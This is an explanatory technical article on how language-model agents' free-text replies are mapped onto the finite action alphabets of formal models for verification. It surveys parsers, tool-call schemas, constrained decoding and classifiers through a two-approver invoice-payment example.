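# Turning the free text of language-model agents into the discrete actions of formal models

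## What is an action alphabet, and why must an agent's text be mapped onto it?

An action alphabet is the finite list of actions that a formal model allows an agent to take. A model of a lift might have three (up, down, open the doors), and a model of an approval procedure might have approve, reject and revise. Computer scientists who prove properties of systems need such a list because the proof has to cover everything the agent could do. Language models produce free text rather than choosing from a fixed list, and companies now run them as agents that answer requests, bargain with one another and trigger payments. Before anyone can prove something about one of these agents, someone has to supply a rule, called the action map, that turns each text into one of the listed actions. The proof covers the agent's behaviour only as that map translates it.

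### Transition systems, Markov chains and model checking

A transition system consists of states, a starting state, and transitions between states, each labelled with an action. In *Verifying that Agents Implement a Communication Language*, Wooldridge (1999) defines the state of a multi-agent system as the list of its agents' individual states. In each transition, one agent acts and the others' states stay the same. A run is an infinite sequence of transitions from the starting state.

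In a Markov chain, the next state is random, with probabilities that depend only on the current state. In a Markov decision process, or MDP, the agent first picks an action, and the next state is then drawn at random with probabilities that depend on both the current state and the action. For example, a walker on a frozen lake who chooses "left" might move left only a third of the time and otherwise slip in a perpendicular direction. A policy is a rule that fixes the agent's choice in every state. Fixing a policy turns the MDP into a Markov chain, because the agent has no choices left to make.

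A safety property states that some bad thing never happens. Wooldridge gives the example that no agent performs a "receive" before another agent has performed the matching "send". Model checking software builds the model, checks every state that a run can reach, and either confirms the property or produces a run that breaks it. If the model includes chance, a probabilistic model checker such as PRISM can compute the probability of the bad thing by combining exhaustive search with numerical methods.

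### Two approvers and a payer

Take a company that pays an invoice only after two approvals. Two language-model agents, A and B, each receive the payment request and write a reply. A third component, the payer, is ordinary code that releases the money when both replies bear the label approve. The action alphabet for A and B is {approve, reject, revise}. Each answers once, and either may answer first. In outline:

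```
no replies yet
   --A: approve-->   A has approved, no reply from B
   --B: approve-->   both have approved
   --payer: pay-->   paid

a reject or a revise from either one  -->  no payment
```

The property to prove is that no payment happens unless both approvers have approved. Each approver has either not answered or given one of three labels, which makes sixteen combinations, and the paid state brings the total to seventeen states. A model checker can easily check that many. The only move into the paid state starts from the combination in which both labels are "approve", so the property holds.

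B, though, writes English. Here are five replies that B might send:

| Reply | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| "Approved, please pay." | None. |
| "Approved once legal signs off." | The approval has a condition, and the alphabet has no symbol for conditions. |
| "I don't see why not." | Most readers would take it as a yes, but it contains no word for approval and does contain a "not". |
| "Approved, but split it over two invoices and correct the date." | It fits approve and it fits revise. |
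| (an empty reply) | There is nothing to read. A crash, a content filter or a timeout could each produce it. |

Suppose the software in between turns the conditional approval into approve. The payer then pays before any lawyer has seen the invoice, and the model checker's verdict stands all the same, since the two labels were approve and approve. The payer acts on the label and never on the sentence, which makes it an executed label. (A descriptive label, such as the speech-act codes that *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) attaches to the free dialogue of game-playing agents, only records what a text meant.)

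### The action map, and what a proof covers

Without an action alphabet, the texts themselves would have to be the actions. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) defines its MDP this way, with token sequences (natural-language replies, code edits and tool calls) as actions. This works for scoring agents but makes exhaustive search infeasible, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows around 10^94 different replies of twenty tokens. The bigger problem is probably that a rule such as "No payment unless both approved" has no meaning over raw strings until someone decides which strings count as approving.

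The action map settles it. Write Σ* for the set of all finite strings of tokens and Act for the action alphabet. The action map is then a function

O : Σ* → Act ∪ {⊥}

where ⊥, the no-parse symbol, means that the text yielded no action. In the payment example O sorts every text that B could ever write into four bins, and only the name of the bin reaches the model. Any reasonable O returns approve for the plain approval and ⊥ for the empty reply. For the three replies in between, the definition gives no guidance. It does require a single value, so the author of O has to drop something: the lawyers' sign-off, say, or the requested changes. What the system does after a ⊥, such as asking again or taking a default action, is a separate decision.

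A tool by Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, puts O to work inside a model checker. They define the agent's policy as

π(s) = O(f(I(s)))

Here s is a state, the function I builds a prompt from it, f is the language model, and O extracts an action from the reply. In one of their tasks, a taxi must not run out of fuel. The prompt contains the taxi's coordinates and remaining fuel, with an instruction to reply with only the name of an action. The tool sends this prompt to f, and if O extracts LEFT from the reply, the tool adds the states that LEFT can lead to. It repeats this for each new state until there are no more. The result is a Markov chain, from which Storm, another probabilistic model checker, computes the exact probability that the taxi runs out of fuel. Gross and colleagues fixed the random seeds so that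 the same prompt always produced the same reply, and they limited the method to agents that choose actions from the present state alone.

So Storm checks the prompt builder, the language model and the action map as one object, and never f by itself, as Gross and colleagues state explicitly. They tested small open models. Llama 3.2, with 3 billion parameters, ran out of fuel with probability 1, and Gemma 3, with 4 billion, with probability 0. The smallest, a DeepSeek-R1 with 1.5 billion, also had probability 0, but it produced two faulty actions in a chain of only six states. When O finds no valid action in a reply, it returns a default action or raises an error, so the default seems to have contributed to that result. The probability alone doesn't show how much was due to the language model. Their O handles invalid replies itself and never outputs ⊥, so without a separate count of faulty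 actions, the result would not show that any had been replaced.

The prompt is just as much a part of what is verified. In a stock-trading task from the same experiments, the prompt includes a sentence telling the language model that any illegal choice counts as HOLD. Changing that sentence could change the model's replies, which would change the Markov chain.

In the payment example, a verified statement about approver B therefore covers one prompt, one language model with its settings, and one O. A team that keeps the language model but replaces a search for the word "approved" with a more sophisticated method has a new system and has to run the check again.

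### When every message carried its own label

In the 1990s, O could be simple because software agents exchanged messages in formal languages. The main ones were KQML (the Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language), which grew out of a research effort that the US defence agency DARPA started around 1990, and FIPA ACL, from a standards body called the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents. Both drew on speech act theory, the philosophical view that people do things by speaking, such as promising, ordering or asking. Labrou, Finin and Peng (1999), in *The current landscape of Agent Communication Languages*, give the example of an agent that wants the price of IBM shares. Its KQML message is a bracketed list that opens with the word ask-one, and the stock server's answer opens with tell. This opening word, called the performative, names the action. The rest of the message consists of keywords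 and values, and KQML software ignored the content itself except to find where it ended.

FIPA ACL looked the same apart from the names of the performatives. FIPA (2002), in the final version of its message format, lists thirteen fields and makes only the performative mandatory. A companion library, also from FIPA (2002), defines twenty-two communicative acts to put in it. B's conditional approval fits this format without strain. Since the payer would carry out the action, B would send an accept-proposal, whose content is a pair: the action, and the conditions of the agreement. Slightly simplified:

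```
(accept-proposal
  :sender    approver-B
  :receiver  payer
  :content   ((action payer (pay invoice))
              (signed-off legal)))
```

A reply like "I don't see why not" could not arise, because the sender had to pick a performative before sending anything. FIPA provided not-understood for messages that made no sense to the receiver, and it was the one act that every compliant agent had to implement. The receiver used it to tell the sender that the message had had no effect, and why. It is a forerunner of ⊥, although ⊥ is only a value inside the receiving system and is not sent back.

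The first word of a message thus named its action. Wooldridge called checking a message's form "of course trivial". The dispute was over whether an agent meant the label it used. Under FIPA's definition, an agent may send inform only if it believes the content, intends the receiver to believe it too, and does not already think that the receiver knows. Verifying an agent against that definition requires showing that the program has the right beliefs, and Wooldridge pointed out that nobody knew how to attribute such beliefs to a program.

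Wooldridge instead proposed a definition of knowledge that can be used in a proof. An agent knows a statement if the statement is true in every state of the system that looks the same to the agent. His sample program sets a variable x to 5, adds 1 until x exceeds 6, and only then informs another agent that x is greater than 6. Because a program has access to its own variables, the eight lines of code are enough to prove that the message is sincere in the required sense. It is hard to see how to run the same proof on a language model, whose state consists of numerical weights and past text rather than a few named variables. Wooldridge (2000), in *Semantic issues in the verification of agent communication languages*, also asked for meanings that an independent observer could check.

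Critics of the belief-based definitions mainly objected that an observer usually can't see inside an agent. *Toolsuite for Implementing Multiagent Systems Based on Communication Protocols* (2025) restates this objection, saying that such definitions do not suit independent agents from different builders, whose internal workings are hidden. The critics preferred to define a message by its public effect. For example, the word "foul" changes the state of a football game when the referee calls it, but not when a player shouts it. Likewise, in the payment example, B's approval counts because the company gave B the power to approve, whatever goes on inside B. But the public view still assumes that everyone can see which act a message performed, which was true in KQML and FIPA ACL.

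Agents built on language models mostly send each other sentences. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) counts this as a gain in expressive power, since natural language carries nuance and social cues that no formal language can encode. That is surely right, but the sender, which knows what it is doing, no longer labels its messages. The receiver has to infer the label, so labelling, which Wooldridge could call trivial, is now the hard part.

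Current standards mostly don't fix what agents' messages mean. Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol that Google launched in 2025 for delegating work between agents, has a fixed vocabulary for the state of a task. According to Ghumare's *A2A v1.0* (2026), a task is always in one of nine states, such as WORKING, COMPLETED or REJECTED, while a message consists of text, raw bytes, a web address or structured data. The states describe the task, not what its messages mean. If B answers "I don't see why not", the task of answering can end in COMPLETED while the payer still doesn't know whether B agreed. The standards body Ecma International deliberately chose natural language for its *Natural Language Interaction Protocol (NLIP)* (2025), which also covers exchanges between AI agents. Its *NLIP overview* says structured text is "not intended as a primary interaction mode". *A Layered Protocol Architecture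 for the Internet of Agents* (2025) argues that protocols old and new mistake agreement on form for agreement on meaning. Any program can parse a message that requests book_flight, but nothing guarantees that both agents understand the same thing by it. This criticism seems fair to the newer protocols but a little unfair to the designers of the 1990s, because semantics had dominated their debates, according to Labrou and colleagues.

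Some recent designs restore explicit labels. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) offers eight performatives modelled on FIPA's, including accept and reject. *Strabo* (Christie, Singh and Chopra, 2026) rebuilds the checkout part of a Google-led shopping protocol as a formal protocol with six actions. Its software works out which of the six an agent may currently take and offers only those, and a language model could in principle choose among them. In *GenCoord* (2026), two agents discuss their plans in free text but wrap each proposal in a COMMIT marker and accept it with ACCEPT_COMMIT. The text of a message can then contradict its label. For example, an agent in B's position could write that legal still has to look at the invoice, yet end the message with a valid ACCEPT_COMMIT.

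## How do parsers and fixed output formats extract an action?

A parser is an action map that looks for a word, a line or a data structure in the reply and ignores what the reply means. When replies vary between runs, the probability of each action also depends on the parser. *Belief-State Engine* (Chattopadhayay and Halder, 2026) defines the probability of an action, such as approve, as the total probability of all the texts that the parser turns into that action.

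Parsers differ mainly in how much they require of the reply. The table shows their results on B's five replies, from the loosest parser to the strictest. We assume that the company wants the payment to wait for both the lawyers and the corrected invoices. No symbol is then correct for the conditional approval, so ⊥ is the best result, while the request for two invoices counts as revise.

| B's reply | Right result | Keyword search | Fixed line or tool call, reply as written | Only the three words permitted |
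|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Approved, please pay." | approve | approve | ⊥ | probably approve |
| "Approved once legal signs off." | ⊥ | approve (wrong) | ⊥ | some symbol, so wrong |
| "I don't see why not." | approve | ⊥ | ⊥ | probably approve |
| "Approved, but split it over two invoices and correct the date." | revise | approve (wrong) | ⊥ | approve or revise |
| (an empty reply) | ⊥ | ⊥ | ⊥ | ⊥ after a crash or timeout, otherwise some symbol |

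In the last column, the software restricts the language model to the three words while it generates, so B never writes the sentence. The entry shows what the model would produce instead.

### Searching for words

The keyword search in the table is four lines long:

```
contains "approv"              -> approve
else contains "reject"         -> reject
else contains "revis" or "correct" -> revise
else                           -> ⊥
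```

The fourth reply contains both "approv" and "correct", so its classification depends on the order of the rules. Putting the revise rule first would fix that reply, but the search would then misclassify "Approved, the date is correct". Negation is a worse problem, because "I have not approved this" contains "approv" and so causes the payer to pay.

*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) gives a measure of how often such searches go wrong on real output. It scored the same answers to competition maths problems twice, first with a rule-based extractor and then with a language model as judge, using almost 5,000 answers per output format. The two methods disagreed on 3.4% of free-form answers and on 10.6% of answers in Markdown, a light markup for headings and lists. The extractor was nearly always the stricter of the two. In Markdown, it rejected 522 answers that the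 judge accepted and accepted 6 that the judge rejected. It typically missed answers such as "10%" where the answer key had "10". In one of the rare reverse cases, the model's final answer was 1, which was wrong, but the extractor gave it credit because the model had mentioned the correct −2 earlier. This kind of error is more worrying for a payment system, because an extractor could likewise read an approver's "I was going to approve this, but no" as an approval.

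These rates measure disagreement rather than error, since the judge can be wrong too. *EuroLLM-22B* (2026) compares both kinds of scoring with human marks on 1,200 answers and cites the comparison as its reason for relying on a language-model judge. Maths is also a hard case for a parser, because the same number can be written in many ways. For multiple-choice questions, which are closer to a three-symbol alphabet, Lee and colleagues found that extracting the letter worked reliably in every format.

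The experiment closest to the payment example is in *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026), where eight models had to answer APPROVE or DENY. Half the replies had to follow a schema in JSON, a standard text format for structured data. The other half were free text, which was searched for the decision using a set of patterns. All 2,880 free-text replies entered the analysis, compared with 2,765 of the 2,880 JSON replies. The measured effect of an emotional story on the decision differed by only 0.2 percentage points between the two formats. So patterns can find a decision in nearly any reply if the prompt tells the model to state one, but the count of successful extractions doesn't measure how often they find the right one.

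### A fixed line

A stricter parser accepts only a line of a prescribed form. The prompt tells B to end with "ACTION: " and one of the three names, and the parser applies the pattern

```
^ACTION: (approve|reject|revise)$
```

where ^ and $ mark the start and end of a line. None of the five sample replies has such a line, so all of them give ⊥. So does "Action: Approve.", because of the capitals and the full stop. A developer can loosen the pattern to accept these variants, and each loosening brings back a little of the risk of the keyword search.

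A strict format makes mistakes visible. *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) distinguishes a clean failure, where the system refuses an action and can ask again, from a silent failure, where a wrong action takes effect without raising an error. In its experiments on code edits, when a file had shifted by one line, edits that gave line numbers silently corrupted 99.1% of files. Edits that quoted the exact text to replace either worked or failed cleanly. The payment system could similarly require B to repeat the invoice number and the amount, because "ACTION: approve the second request" can approve the wrong request if someone reorders the queue.

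The line can still contradict the text above it, as the ACCEPT_COMMIT marker can in *GenCoord*, and checking the line alone will not reveal the contradiction.

### Schemas and tool calls

Tool calls replace the line with a data structure. The developer supplies a list of functions, each with a name and a schema that fixes its parameters and their types. For the payment example, one function is enough:

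```
{"name": "decide", "arguments": {"decision": "approve"}}
```

The software reads the JSON, looks up the name and checks the arguments against the schema, which allows only three values for "decision". Each step can fail, so *Replan for Error Recovery* (2026) counts missing calls, calls that the software cannot parse, and calls that parse but violate the schema. All of these become ⊥.

Rates of malformed calls vary widely between models. In the same experiments, Qwen3-VL-2B, a model with 2 billion parameters, made at least one format error in 1,351 of 1,503 episodes, though it later returned to valid calls in all of them. *AgentEscapeBench* (2026) tested larger models on puzzles with unfamiliar tools. Claude Opus 4.6 made no calls in the wrong format at any of four difficulty levels, and GPT-5 was the only model to make more than a few. GPT-5 also left out required parameters 8.7 times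 per puzzle at the second level, and MiniMax-M2 did so 13.4 times per puzzle at the hardest. Opus 4.6 left them out at most 0.3 times per puzzle at any level. Because no single error rate applies to all language models, a developer building a formal model has to measure the rate for each combination of language model and schema.

A wrong tool name is a clear case of ⊥. In an example from *CostBench* (2025), a model called "Attraction_Finish" when the list contained only "Attraction_Finish_from_Step1_3Steps". But the most common failure in that benchmark was a call to a real tool whose inputs did not exist yet, because the model had skipped a step. In a transition system, such a call is a symbol that belongs to the action alphabet but labels no transition from the current state. A schema that lists all the tools at every turn won't catch this error, but one limited to the currently possible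 actions, as in *Strabo*, will.

Calls can also pass every check and still be wrong. In *Agent Seer* (2026), a system that generates test scenarios with tool calls, 223 records failed mainly because an argument had the wrong value, against 35 for wrong format and 31 for wrong type. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) reports a 2024 finding that when a user's request lacked a required parameter, models tended to invent a plausible value instead of asking for it. The counts in *Agent Seer* suggest that values are still the weak point two years later. For B, "decision" is a required parameter, so a model that hasn't reached a decision must still fill it in.

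Althoubi tested how well checks of form catch errors in shell commands, the text instructions that operate a computer. Checking the syntax and whether the named program exists raised no false alarms on 1,986 valid commands and caught half of 7,944 invalid ones. The one-half figure partly reflects the test set, which he built from four equally large kinds of error, two of which these checks address. He is still right that the checks use information about the command and the computer, but not about what the model was trying to do.

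### Constrained decoding

All the parsers so far read a finished reply. Constrained decoding prevents malformed replies while the model is still writing. A language model writes one token at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one. With constrained decoding, the software first works out which tokens could still lead to a permitted reply. It then sets the probability of all others to zero (this is the mask), rescales the rest to sum to one, and draws from them.

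Willard and Louf (2023), in *Efficient Guided Generation for Large Language Models*, showed how to do this quickly when a regular expression describes the permitted replies. A regular expression is a pattern that can be checked by a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states that reads one character at a time. Their example uses a pattern for decimal numbers and a vocabulary of five tokens: "A", ".", "42", ".2" and "1". At the start, the automaton can read every token except "A", so "A" gets probability zero. If the model then draws ".2", the automaton moves to a state that doesn't allow a second decimal point, which leaves only "42" and "1". Checking the whole vocabulary at every step would be slow, so Willard and Louf run each token through the automaton from every state in advance and store the results in an index. During generation, the software only looks up the current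 state.

For the payment example, the pattern is `approve|reject|revise`. Suppose the vocabulary splits these words into "app", "rove", "re", "ject" and "vise". The first mask allows only "app" and "re". After "re", the next mask allows only "ject" and "vise". After a complete word, the mask allows only the token that ends the reply.

Nested JSON needs more than a finite automaton, because the decoder must track how many brackets are open. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) uses an incremental parser, which takes the unfinished text and returns the set of tokens that may come next. At the time, this was impossible with commercial models because their providers did not expose the token probabilities. Some providers have since built this token masking into their services. *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification*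 (2026) makes it nearly as fast as ordinary generation.

Su and Wen (2026), in *Learning CLI Agents with Structured Action Credit under Selective Observation*, use the method for an agent that works through a command line. Every reply must belong to one of two regular languages:

```
<name>submit_code</name><plan> ... </plan><code> ... </code>
<name>submit_answer</name><plan> ... </plan><answer> ... </answer>
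```

A reply of the first kind contains a shell script for the system to run, and one of the second kind ends the task. Each field must have at least one character, and the regular expression sets its maximum length. The parser returns Code for the first kind, Ans for the second and ⊥ for everything else, together with the positions of the fields.

Both languages begin with the same characters, so the mask fixes the model's output up to "submit_". Whether "code" or "answer" comes next depends on the model's probabilities. Inside each field, the model writes freely until it closes the field or reaches the limit, after which the mask allows only the closing tag. Every completed reply is therefore a Code or an Ans, and ⊥ occurs only if something interrupts the generation.

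Because the name field comes before the plan, the model outputs one of the two symbols before it writes anything about what to do next. The alphabet is also very coarse. Code stands for every possible shell script, harmless or not, so a model checker given only the symbol can't determine whether a script deletes anything. Su and Wen handle this outside the parser, with a filter for a few destructive patterns and a sandbox that confines all writing to one directory.

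### A valid symbol can still be the wrong one

Constrained decoding guarantees that a completed reply belongs to the action alphabet, but not that it is the action the model's reasoning supports. Lee and colleagues provide the clearest measurements of this. Across six open-weight models (models with downloadable parameters) and four formats, masking raised the share of validly formatted replies from 55.7% to 92.2%, while the share of correct answers went from 57.3% to 55.7%. The remaining invalid replies probably hit a length limit. In one extreme case, GPT-5.4-nano, restricted to a format with XML tags, filled its answer field with phrases like "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints". Its replies were all correctly formatted, but its accuracy on those maths problems was 29.5%, compared with 86.7% for an older version of the model with the same prompt and mask.

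The mask can also change the relative probabilities of the permitted actions. Suppose B may reply only "approve" or "revise", followed by the token that ends the reply. Without a mask, the model starts with "approve" 60% of the time, but it stops after that word in only 10% of those cases and nearly always continues with "once legal signs off". When it starts with "revise", it stops there 90% of the time.

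| | First token | Stops there | Bare word, no mask | Share of bare words | With mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| approve | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 14% | 60% |
| revise | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.36 | 86% | 40% |

Among the replies that would have been valid without the mask, "revise" is six times as common as "approve". With the mask, "approve" is more common, by 60 to 40. Both words are legal first tokens, so the mask doesn't change how often a reply starts with each. But it then blocks "once", so a reply that would have been a conditional approval becomes a plain one.

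Park, Wang and colleagues (2024) demonstrated the effect with a real model, Mixtral, in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*. They asked it for a string of zeros and ones ending in 1, and about 90% of its replies did end in 1. They then imposed a grammar that allowed only 00000 and the five-digit strings starting with 1. The share ending in 1 dropped to 30%, because any reply that started with 0 had to become 00000.

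Their remedy, grammar-aligned decoding, is meant to reproduce the "share of bare words" column. It multiplies the probability of each next token by the chance that the model, continuing without a mask, would finish with a permitted reply. In the example those chances are 0.1 and 0.9, which gives 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 and 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, the correct proportions. Ordinary masking treats every chance above zero as if it were 1. Computing the true chances is intractable in general, because it means summing over all possible continuations. Park and colleagues' algorithm, ASAp, starts from the ordinary mask, generates replies, records how much probability the mask removed, and corrects its estimates. With enough samples it converges on the right distribution.

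It is slow, though, and took up to 20 times as long as plain masking when Özgü, Wu and colleagues measured it in *The Parser Already Knows* (2026). They instead train a small model, once per grammar, to predict the chance of a valid ending from the state of the parser. By a standard measure of divergence, this came on average four to five times closer to the target distribution than masking did, and it took at most a quarter longer. *GrammarRL* (2026) trains the language model itself with the mask switched on.

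An alphabet of three words doesn't need these methods. Software with access to the probabilities can compute each complete word's probability and divide it by the sum of all three. A word may split into tokens in several ways, though, and *Tokenization as Finite-State Transduction* (2024) points out that a model's output depends on the split as well as the spelling. A more serious problem is that alignment restores only the proportions among valid replies. In the example, 54% of B's unrestricted replies would have been conditional approvals, and the aligned distribution leaves them out.

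### Do strict formats harm reasoning?

A 2024 study by Tam and colleagues found that models answered less accurately when they had to reason inside a format. Later work has mostly confirmed the drop but disputed its cause. Lee and colleagues measured the effect of the instruction to use a format separately from the effect of the mask that enforces it. On the six open-weight models, the instruction alone lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points, and the mask lowered it by a further 1.6. Three newer commercial models, given the instruction without the mask, lost almost no accuracy, and some of their scores improved. Part of the apparent drop came from the parser. When a language-model judge replaced the rule-based extractor, the average loss on the maths problems shrank from 10.1 points to 6.6.

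The loss is largest when the format leaves the model no room to reason before answering. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) tested GPT-4o-mini, a model from 2024, on hard maths problems. It solved 60% in free text, 51% when the reply could be any valid JSON, 34% when the prompt demanded an elaborate schema, and 10% when it had to answer immediately with a function call, writing only the arguments and no reasoning. With more capable models the loss is often small. On a task about editing text in images, *Mind the Gap* (2026) found that free text scored higher than JSON by 0.087 for GPT-4o but by only 0.010 for Claude, on a scale from 0 to 1.

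Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, prove that masking cannot make the correct answer less likely if the prompt and the reasoning stay the same and the mask permits that answer. At each token of the correct answer, the permitted tokens hold some share of the model's probability. Masking changes the probability of the correct answer from P to P/Z, where Z is the product of these shares and is at most 1. In tests on eleven open models, masked decoding matched or beat unmasked decoding with the same prompt and format. The gains reached 17.4% when the mask also excluded impossible answers, such as a five-letter answer to a question that calls for four letters.

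The theorem is correct but less reassuring for an approval system than it seems. Suppose "revise" is the correct answer in the two-word example. The mask raises its probability from 0.36 to 0.40, consistent with the theorem, but also raises the probability of a bare "approve" from 0.06 to 0.60. Accuracy improves because unreadable replies and wrong answers count as equally bad in the proof, as in most benchmarks. They are very different for the payer, since a false "approve" releases money and ⊥ need not. A developer could keep the benefits of the mask without this side effect by adding a fourth permitted word, such as "unclear", to represent ⊥.

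Both camps broadly recommend letting the model reason in free text first and enforcing the format only afterwards. Lee and colleagues did this with two calls, one to answer and one to reformat. Compared with a single formatted reply, this significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 combinations of model, task and format and worsened it in 2. Nguyen and colleagues also tested a version that switches the mask on partway through a single reply, which added fewer than 15 tokens. With either method, B would write a paragraph of reasoning followed by one of the permitted words.

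## How do classifiers choose an action when the text does not name one?

A developer can make B end its reply with a permitted word only if they control B's prompt. If B belongs to another company, the payer may receive a reply such as "I don't see why not", which contains no permitted word, so the keyword search returns ⊥. A classifier uses the meaning of the reply, so it can recognise this as an approval. It can also choose the wrong label, and the error can't be detected from the label alone.

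### The nearest action

One of the simplest classifiers turns the reply and each action into vectors and picks the closest action. Huang, Abbeel and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners*, did this for a simulated household with 42 basic actions, such as "walk" and "open", that combine with objects. A language model such as GPT-3 wrote plans in ordinary English. Some steps, such as "microwave the chocolate milk", matched no action in the simulator. A second language model therefore converted each step and each permitted action into an embedding, a list of numbers that comes out similar for texts with similar meanings. The similarity between a written step t and an action a is the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

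C(t, a) = f(t) · f(a) / (‖f(t)‖ ‖f(a)‖)

The system added to this score a weighted term for the probability the first model had assigned to its own sentence, and chose the action with the highest total. If the highest total fell below a cut-off, the plan ended, which amounts to returning ⊥. Otherwise the chosen action replaced the sentence in the prompt, so the first model planned its next step from the action the simulator would execute.

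The share of executable plans rose from 18% to 79%, but human judges found the plans correct less often. As with constrained decoding, it was easier to get a valid symbol than the right one. A cut-off is only a partial remedy, as B's conditional approval shows. "Approved once legal signs off" shares its topic and main word with "approve", so its vector probably lies close to that action. The cut-off catches only replies that are far from every action, so it would likely miss this one. A developer could add a fourth description, such as "approves on a condition", and map it to ⊥.

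### The most probable option

A language model can also score the options directly. The developer gives it a prompt x and computes how probable each option would be as the continuation. The prompt can put the payment request to B's own model, in which case B never writes a reply, or it can show B's finished reply to another model and ask what it means. For an option a made of ℓ tokens, three scores are common:

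```
raw probability         P(a | x)
average log-likelihood  (1/ℓ) · Σ log P(a_j | x, a_1 ... a_(j-1))
relative probability    P(a | x) / P(a | x0)
```

The raw score is lower for long or unusual wordings, regardless of their meaning. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, give the example of someone who wants to submerge himself in water and must choose between a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup and a puddle. A language model puts much of its probability on "bathtub", which isn't on the list, leaving little for the rare phrase "whirlpool bath". The average corrects for length, while the relative score corrects for rarity. An option gets a high relative score if the actual question makes it much more likely than x0 does, where x0 is a short neutral prompt such as "the answer is:".

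No scoring formula is best on every task. With the largest GPT-3, the three scores gave 33.2%, 43.8% and 58.0% accuracy on a set of science questions, but 57.6%, 77.2% and 53.5% on a task about continuing a passage. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) gives a condition under which counting synonyms cannot change the winner, which is that all the probability outside the list is smaller than the gap between the top two options. If "approve" has probability 0.50, "revise" 0.20 and everything unlisted 0.25, the gap is 0.30, so "approve" wins however the 0.25 is shared out.

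Scores also combine easily with knowledge about the current state. *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (2022), on robots that follow spoken-style instructions, multiplies the probability of each skill's description by the probability that the skill is possible at that moment. In the payment example, the second factor would be zero for a vote from an approver who has already voted. The main practical obstacle is that some closed models do not provide probabilities. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026) therefore ranks options by average log-likelihood for open-weight models but uses the generated text of closed ones.

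### The likeliest option and the stated answer

A classifier can compare the probabilities that B's own model assigns to "approve", "reject" and "revise". This yields a label without any text to interpret, but the model may have been about to write something else. Most such methods look only at the first token of the reply. If the reply would have been "I don't see why not", the first token is "I", and the software chooses the most probable of three action words that all have tiny probabilities.

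*Look at the Text* (2024) explains that researchers began ranking the options because early models such as the original GPT-3 followed instructions so poorly that their text was often uninterpretable. Chat models later learned to open with "Sure" or to decline, so their first token may not indicate an answer. *My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compared the highest-scoring first token with the answer in the text on survey and exam questions. For Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, the two differed on 66.2% of survey questions and 51.4% of exam questions. For the 70-billion version, they differed on about 13% of each. Refusals caused many of the mismatches, but far from all.

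The first token of a reply can match a permitted answer without being the model's choice. Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling*, cite the reply "A possible answer could be C", which a first-token reading scores as A. They write the beginning of the reply for the model, for example "my answer is:", and score the next token. This raised average accuracy over fourteen benchmarks by 1.8 to 25.9 points for each of the eight models they tested.

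However, answers read from first-token scores can change with how the options are presented. *Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) had open-weight models predict people's answers to political surveys. It varied the presentation of the options (written out or lettered, in normal or reversed order) and measured whether the predicted answer stayed the same, using kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. For models with 32 to 70 billion parameters, kappa was 0.27 with first-token scores and only 0.32 with the prefix "My answer is". It was 0.76 when the model first answered freely and then classified its own text, and 0.74 when a JSON schema forced a choice.

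*Scoring the Wrong Question* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a purer case of the failure. Each prompt quoted a multiple-choice question, including its instruction to answer A, B, C or D, then asked how many of a hundred readers would get it right. The permitted replies were 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. On 118 of 120 such prompts, the most probable next token for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 was an answer letter, because the model was answering the quoted question first. The five permitted numbers together had a median probability of about 10⁻¹⁵, but rescaling their probabilities to sum to one produced what looked like an ordinary forecast. Across three Qwen3 models, these forecasts were no better than chance at separating readers who answered correctly from those who did not. Deleting the quoted instruction removed nearly all the answer letters. A payment request that contains the line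 "Reply yes or no" could cause the same failure in a system that scores "approve", "reject" and "revise".

Guo and colleagues call the total probability of the permitted options before rescaling "option mass". A low value is a warning sign that can be checked without labelled data, but option mass alone doesn't establish how good the model's answers are. Starting the reply with "Out of 100 such readers, about" raised the median mass above 0.99 on the Qwen3 models, but the forecasts still had a larger squared error than always guessing 50%. In a separate test on trivia questions, "True" and "False" had almost no mass, yet comparing their probabilities still ranked the models' correct answers above their wrong ones quite reliably.

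First-token scores sum to one, so someone might use them as the transition probabilities of a Markov chain. This would be a fairly serious mistake, because the chain would describe an agent that answers in a single token rather than the agent the company runs, which writes sentences.

### Trained classifiers and prompted labellers

The alternative is to let B write and to label the result. Researchers on dialogue call the function of an utterance, such as offering, accepting or asking, its dialogue act. To train a classifier, people first label a sample of messages. A network then assigns each message m a score z for every action, and the scores become probabilities:

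P(a | m) = exp(z_a) / Σ_b exp(z_b)

Training adjusts the network to make the human labels more probable. In use, the classifier returns the action with the highest probability, or ⊥ if that probability is below a threshold.

A prompted labeller does not need to be trained for the task. Its prompt lists and defines the actions, shows the message, and asks for one label. The output is also text and has to be parsed, but a schema with three or four permitted values usually solves this. The labeller could also follow an instruction in the message instead of labelling it. If B writes "Answer yes or no: has legal signed off?", the labeller could answer B, much as the Qwen3 models answered the quoted question.

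Wang and colleagues compared both kinds on the survey replies of five models. They labelled 2,070 replies by hand and kept a fifth of them for testing.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| String matching | 55% |
| Mistral 7B, prompted without examples | 35% |
| Mistral 7B, prompted with four examples | 72% |
| Mistral 7B, trained on 80 labelled replies | 96% |
| Mistral 7B, trained on 1,000 labelled replies | 99% |

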